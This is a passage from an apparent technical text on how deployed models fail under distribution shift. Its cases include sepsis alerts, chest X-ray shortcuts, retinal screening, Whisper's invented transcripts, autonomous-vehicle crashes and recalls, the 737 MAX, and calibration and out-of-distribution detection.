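In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The table shows the results at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

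| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so the gap between the two AUCs doesn't measure distribution shift alone. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from a clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, but an order for antibiotics, like surgical ink around a skin lesion, mostly shows what a doctor already suspects. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and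 colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and triggered an alert, but hadn't received antibiotics in time. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts, and it's impossible to tell from old records whether an alert would have changed their treatment.

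Results at other hospitals varied widely. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite evaluations of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. The figure was 31.4% when sepsis at any time during the hospital stay was counted, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

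### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues evaluated both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Because both versions scored the same patients, easier cases can't explain the improvement. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to these results.

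| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have detected fewer at Michigan. A higher AUC didn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct, partly because sepsis was over three times as common there.

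The last row matters because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If none of them would have received a useful alert, the model's 60% detection rate at Michigan falls to about 42% when all septic patients there are counted.

Results may vary between hospitals partly because some had more easy cases. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of all visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and a model can get a high AUC partly by ranking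 septic patients above people with minor injuries. The AUC in Wong and colleagues' study was also highest at the two health systems with the shortest typical stays.

The method of counting alerts matters even more. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy on 31,951 hospital stays. Using only the highest relevant score from each stay, as most studies do, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked the scores hour by hour and counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The second result is closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts one at a time experiences.

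Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms caused correct alerts for the same patients to be muted later.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Researchers can study the causes of a decline more closely when they train the model themselves. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When set to detect at least 95% of pneumonia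 cases, it also flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia from NIH and Mount Sinai and 77% of those from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training data. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 when tested only on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 when tested only on NIH's. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's, so in the combined test, roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861.

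A network can easily learn such a rule from the images. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Most regions of an NIH image were also enough on their own to identify its source, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem.

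The researchers built five training sets of equal size to test whether networks use this difference when diagnosing pneumonia. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
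| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better on images from Indiana. It is less certain that accuracy in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% interval for the 0.641 is therefore wide, from 0.552 to 0.730.

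Training a model for a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict it.

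Early models for detecting COVID-19 were trained on positive and negative images from different collections, which made shortcuts almost unavoidable. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

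DeGrave and colleagues used several methods to find out what the networks relied on. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. A second type of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, often added or removed those markers as well as changing the lungs. The most direct evidence came from swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

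They also checked other explanations for the loss. It persisted with simpler networks. It also persisted when they counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how cases were defined is unlikely to have caused it.

External validation can miss a shortcut that works in both the original and the external data. The position of the patient's shoulders differed between positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained in Valencia may also have come from shortcuts. Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those three may contain other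 shortcuts.

### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

An accurate model can still serve patients badly if it can't use the images a clinic produces. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to find those who need treatment. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used a Google model to assess these photographs. Nurses had typically waited one or two weeks for a specialist's assessment, while the model was designed to give a result in ten minutes.

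Google had designed the system to reject poor-quality photographs, which is safer than guessing. But nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images in the study by Beede and colleagues. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said a clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

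Accuracy figures that cover only accepted images omit the patients whose images were rejected. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the system rejects 20 of their photographs, and the model detects 90% of the cases in the other 80, which is 72 patients. If half of the 20 attend the second appointment and a specialist diagnoses them all, the total is 82, fewer than the 90 a reader would expect from the model's sensitivity.

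The rate of ungradable photographs depends heavily on who takes them. In a study that MDedge reported, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable in primary care, where medical assistants took them, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics with a trained photographer.

Google's model did well in practice on usable photographs. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. The study excluded patients if either eye couldn't be photographed, so its results don't contradict the problems the nurses described.

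Other products and cameras gave much worse results. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested an algorithm on photographs that field workers in India took with handheld cameras, without dilating the patients' pupils. The algorithm had been developed on photographs that experts took with table-top cameras after dilation. It found 62.7% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 29.6% of its referrals were correct. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several algorithms for India's public health system. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%, so good results for one retinal algorithm are little evidence about another.

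### Invented sentences in speech transcripts

Speech recognition software can produce text even when the input contains nothing to transcribe. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority.

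A 1% rate per clip can add up over a long conversation. If a consultation were as long as 30 clips, and each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be 26%. The figure for an ordinary consultation could be lower, because people with aphasia often pause to search for words, and Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

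The usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, is poorly suited to finding such errors:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

An invented ten-word sentence about a drug adds only one percentage point to the error rate of a 1,000-word transcript. For a silent recording, the error rate is undefined because there are no spoken words to divide by. Researchers therefore test silence and noise separately, by counting how often a model produces any text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a test in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Other systems have the same problem. On a different set of noise recordings, four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of files, while the model proposed in *Whisper-Aware LLM*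 (2026) did so for 4.5%.

Clinics use speech recognition to draft notes of consultations, often with a language model that summarises the transcript. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* mentions imagined medical treatments among the text Whisper has made up. An invented treatment is hard to spot because it reads like the rest of the note, and a summary may repeat it but omit the odd context that would have revealed the error. The AphasiaBank study doesn't measure how often this happens in clinics or how often doctors catch it. Doctors can check a suspicious sentence against the recording only if the clinic has kept the recording.

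### Treatment, drift and monitoring

Sepsis models are harder to evaluate because treatment affects the outcome used to judge them. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so their count left out untreated septic patients.

Alerts can also change the records used to evaluate them. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are for patients who really have sepsis. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 15 other patients whose organs are failing for a different reason, the records will show 35 correct alerts. Conversely, an alert can lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage, so the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the useful alert counts as false.

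Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their results. It could also have favoured the new version over the old one, since staff saw only the new version's alerts. Recorded sepsis rates in their study stayed close to historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta, Tuttle and their respective colleagues avoided the effect by running silent trials, in which clinicians couldn't see the scores. But silent trials can't show whether alerts help patients, and Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths or other effects on health.

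A model's performance can also drift, or change over time, after installation. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, although they had trained the model on patients from early 2023. This is encouraging, but the study could have missed a small decline because, with about 240 septic patients a week, chance alone would move the weekly AUC by up to about 0.03 in either direction. The study also covered less than half a year, with no autumn and little of winter.

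If performance declines, the cause may be hard to find. A new laboratory machine, an influx of older patients and a change in how readily doctors order cultures could all lower the AUC in the same month. Each calls for a different response. Retraining may help when the patients have changed, but if the new data contain a recording error, the model could learn it. Wong and colleagues note that drift caused by changes in clinicians' behaviour has no standard solution.

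Monitoring is easier when experts can work out the correct answer later from the stored input. Google's retinal algorithm has screened more than 600,000 patients in India, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on a random sample of 4,537 of them. Its sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate, not healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google, and overall figures can't show whether accuracy changed over time. But later treatment can't alter a stored photograph, so a hospital could repeat the check every few months and compare the results.

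## Investigations of accidents and recalls

Accident investigators start from one failure and work backwards through recordings, software and company records. Their reports can show in detail how a wrong input or a misread scene led to a harmful action, but not how often this happens. Studies of hospital software, by contrast, count errors across thousands of patients.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

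On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving in autonomous mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor failures. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

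| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
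| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. One position gives no speed, so the prediction went back to "stationary". When a class lasted long enough to supply a second position, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Neither prediction had the woman crossing the road. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second crosses a lane of that road in about three seconds, by which time a "stationary" prediction is wrong by the width of the lane.

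ImageNet-P measures the same instability in classification from frame to frame. In Tempe, this instability was dangerous mainly because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. A tracker that kept those positions could have predicted that the object would cross the car's path without identifying it.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed speed, and only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

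The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator until the second had passed. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, the software sounded the alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

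The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at its limit from that moment, its speed at impact would have been

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 miles per hour. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits. The failure to predict her path therefore probably mattered more than the one-second delay.

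### The operator and the company

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

It also listed failures at Uber that contributed to the crash: poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely reviewed the in-car video of them. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona.

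Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system works, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a crash dummy.

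After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. This is weak evidence of general safety because Uber made the changes with this crash in mind. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms after removing the delay, so either the original fear of false alarms was exaggerated or the newer software raised fewer of them.

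### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the investigation had grown to nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In several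 cases FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning system of this kind adds little protection if it fails in the same conditions as the system it monitors. Suppose that, in glare, FSD misses the car ahead in 1% of encounters and the warning also fails in 1%. If the failures were independent, both would occur in one encounter in 10,000. If the warning also fails half the time when glare hides the car from FSD, both occur in one in 200.

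The trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, which led Uber to delay braking, also applies to warnings. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the software miss more real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

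Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new method of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had installed the detection update or in which cars.

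Much of Tesla's technical defence is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the regulator to keep its marked answers confidential permanently, saying they could help competitors and people who wanted to "smear Tesla's brand". It made a similar request in 2025 for a presentation on photon counting. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another answer that has no public version.

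Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for everything related to it. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented the crashes. Uber's test car hit the woman in Tempe even though its radar and lidar had both detected her several seconds earlier.

The letter also asks Tesla whether public statements about FSD are accurate, including Tesla's claim that it "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such statements may watch the road less carefully in the conditions where FSD most needs supervision.

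The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the nine crashes and "Radar Saves Us". The investigation remains open, and the defect is still an allegation rather than an official finding.

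Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate for glare or fog, because that would also require the distance FSD had driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help to compare FSD with manual driving, but not for mileage by visibility. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told the regulator that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

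### Recalls of driverless cars

Companies usually fix recalled driverless cars with a software update rather than a workshop repair. In May 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. It had already updated the cars' software before the recall.

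A chain across a driveway is easy for a person to see but hard for a detector. It is thin, so few laser pulses land on it, and the road continues behind it. Chains are also rare, so missing them would barely lower a detector's average score.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in the same month after a crash in Las Vegas. The robotaxi's software predicted that a car approaching from a driveway would continue into the road, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped at the edge of the road instead, and the robotaxi couldn't brake in time. As in Tempe, the sensors had detected the other road user, but the software predicted the wrong path. In this case it predicted too much movement, so a simple rule to assume more movement would not have prevented both crashes.

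Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such cases and reported more after Waymo's first software update. A stopped bus is a familiar object, but its flashing lights and extended stop sign change what other drivers are allowed to do. The repeated violations show that updating the software does not prove the problem is fixed. Waymo needed evidence from new encounters with school buses as well as from replays of the old ones.

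These recalls reveal real weaknesses, but their number is a poor measure of safety. A company that records every minor collision and reports it promptly may issue more recalls than one with worse software and poorer records.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong input can cause a disaster even in software that doesn't use machine learning. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

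On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably calibrated it wrongly. MCAS, the software that automatically lowered the nose when the measured angle was too high, was meant to stop once the nose dropped and the reading fell. But the error was so large that the reading stayed high even when the nose was too low. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and MCAS pushed it down again each time, until the aircraft crashed and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to about 75 degrees while the other showed about 15, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

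Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests of this assumption had not included all the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor sets off. In the Lion Air crash, the pilots also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS controlled, and landed safely. Pilots could therefore handle the fault, but not dependably enough to be the main protection.

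The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once for each steep-angle event, and the pilots can always overpower it. These changes limit the harm from a wrong value even when the cause of the error is unknown.

The same principle applies to systems with learned components, where a single doubtful input should not be able to trigger a powerful action repeatedly. The lesson about human backup also applies, since Boeing and Uber both assumed that people would respond faster and more reliably than they did. The repair is harder to copy. MCAS applied a fixed rule to one number, so engineers could work out what it would do with any value, but nobody can list every image that will make a detector miss a car. Comparing two cameras also helps less than comparing two angle sensors, because the same glare can hide a car from both cameras,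 and the comparison would then reveal no error.

### Outdated records and the strike on Minab

Uncorrupted data can also become wrong when the world changes. Suppose a database lists a building as a military store, and the building later becomes a school. The coordinates are still correct and every field has a valid value in the right format, so a program that checks for missing or impossible values will not detect the error. As in concept shift, the relation between the location and its correct label has changed.

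Outdated intelligence is one proposed explanation for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

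The public evidence doesn't show what part, if any, a model's output played in selecting the school as a target. If analysts supplied an old record and officers approved the target from it, the same strike could have happened without AI. If software ranked the target highly or summarised the evidence without its date, it could have made the old record look more reliable than it was. If warnings were ignored, as reported, that would suggest a third failure, in which someone had the correct information but it didn't stop the strike.

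The pace of the attacks is weak evidence on this question. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, and they may have prepared the list long before. Pace does affect how many errors get through. If 1% of 1,000 records were out of date and no one rechecked them, ten strikes would rely on old information. To find out what happened in Minab, investigators would need to know how old the record was, what the software produced from it, and what information the people who approved the strike had.

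## Whether models recognise unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid some harmful errors by detecting when it is likely to be wrong and passing the decision to a person or a safer procedure. It could use the model's confidence score or a separate score of how much an input differs from the training data, but both become less reliable under distribution shift.

### Confidence under shift

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort a model's $n$ answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ answers, the expected calibration error is

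$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

Distribution shift can raise calibration error sharply. In the earlier example with a shortcut and a sound feature, the model's confidence matches its accuracy in training conditions. After the shift, it is still 98.7% confident when the two features agree but is right only 80% of the time, and it is still 82.6% confident when they conflict but is right only 20% of the time. The calibration error rises from zero to 41 percentage points.

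Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this on image classifiers, using 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. They also tested several remedies. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores $L_c$ by a constant $T$, which the developer chooses on ordinary held-out data, before turning them into probabilities:

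$$p_c = \frac{e^{L_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{L_k/T}}$$

If the scores of two classes differ by 5, confidence is 99.3% with $T = 1$ and 92.4% with $T = 2$. Dropout averages many runs of one network, with different random parts switched off in each run, and an ensemble averages ten networks with different random starting points. The table shows calibration error in percentage points across the 80 damaged versions of each test set. The 75th percentile is the error that a quarter of the versions met or exceeded.

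| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undamaged images, but a constant that suits those images is too small for badly damaged ones. It also raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points on a table of advertising data with randomly replaced entries. Ensembles did best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but needed about five times as much computation as one.

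Inputs from unknown classes were harder still. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Confidence in small decision models

These networks are old, but some models from 2026 have similar problems. Delaunay (2026, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*) audited seven open models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without generating text. Such models can route requests or decide whether a case needs a person's attention. On ordinary questions about whether one sentence follows from another, their calibration errors ranged from 2.4 to 7.1 points. On HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences often suggest the wrong answer, the two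 smallest models had errors of about 18 and 19 points, while the five larger ones had errors between 2.5 and 8.7 points.

Good calibration on one task is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on another. Gemma4-8B, a general language model that Delaunay included for comparison, had a calibration error of 28.6 points on the ordinary sentence pairs but 0.3 on invented emergency-room notes when it answered with a single token.

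Temperature scaling reduced one small model's error on HANS from 18.9 to 3.7 points, but Delaunay chose the scaling constant using other HANS questions with known answers. A developer who has no labelled examples from the new conditions can't do this.

Delaunay also added typing errors to 20% of the longer content words, leaving words such as "not" intact. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 11.3 points across six decision models, and 6% to 16% of answers changed. Adding an irrelevant sentence, or removing capitals and punctuation, changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

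The effect of typing errors on calibration is much less certain, because Delaunay reported it for only one model, Tev1-0.8B, with 150 questions per task. The model's calibration error rose by 4.9 points on ordinary sentence pairs and 5.9 on HANS, and hardly changed on the emergency notes, but all three 95% intervals include zero. The typing errors changed only 3% of its answers about the emergency notes, but it had classified only 62% of the clean notes correctly.

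The software that ran these models, Ollama, also reports a number called "confidence", which is only a rescaled version of the highest probability. With $K$ possible answers, it is

$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

For probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, this formula gives 0.844. An earlier version of Ollama used a different one, which gives 0.632. If a clinic's system referred every case below 0.8 to a nurse, it would have referred this case before the update and decided it automatically afterwards, although the model hadn't changed.

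### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input and flags it if the score suggests that it is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard baseline in 2017, which flags an input if the model's highest class probability is low. But the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to none of them, and they depend only on differences between the raw class scores. With two classes, raw scores of 10 and 5 give 99.3% confidence, and so do scores of 2 and −3, although the second pair may reflect weak evidence for both classes. The energy score, $-\log \sum_c e^{L_c}$, where $L_c$ is the raw score for class $c$, also depends on how large the raw scores are. It is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and a higher value suggests a less familiar input.

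Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that it computes just before the class scores. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from the average $\mu_c$ for class $c$, relative to how much they usually vary:

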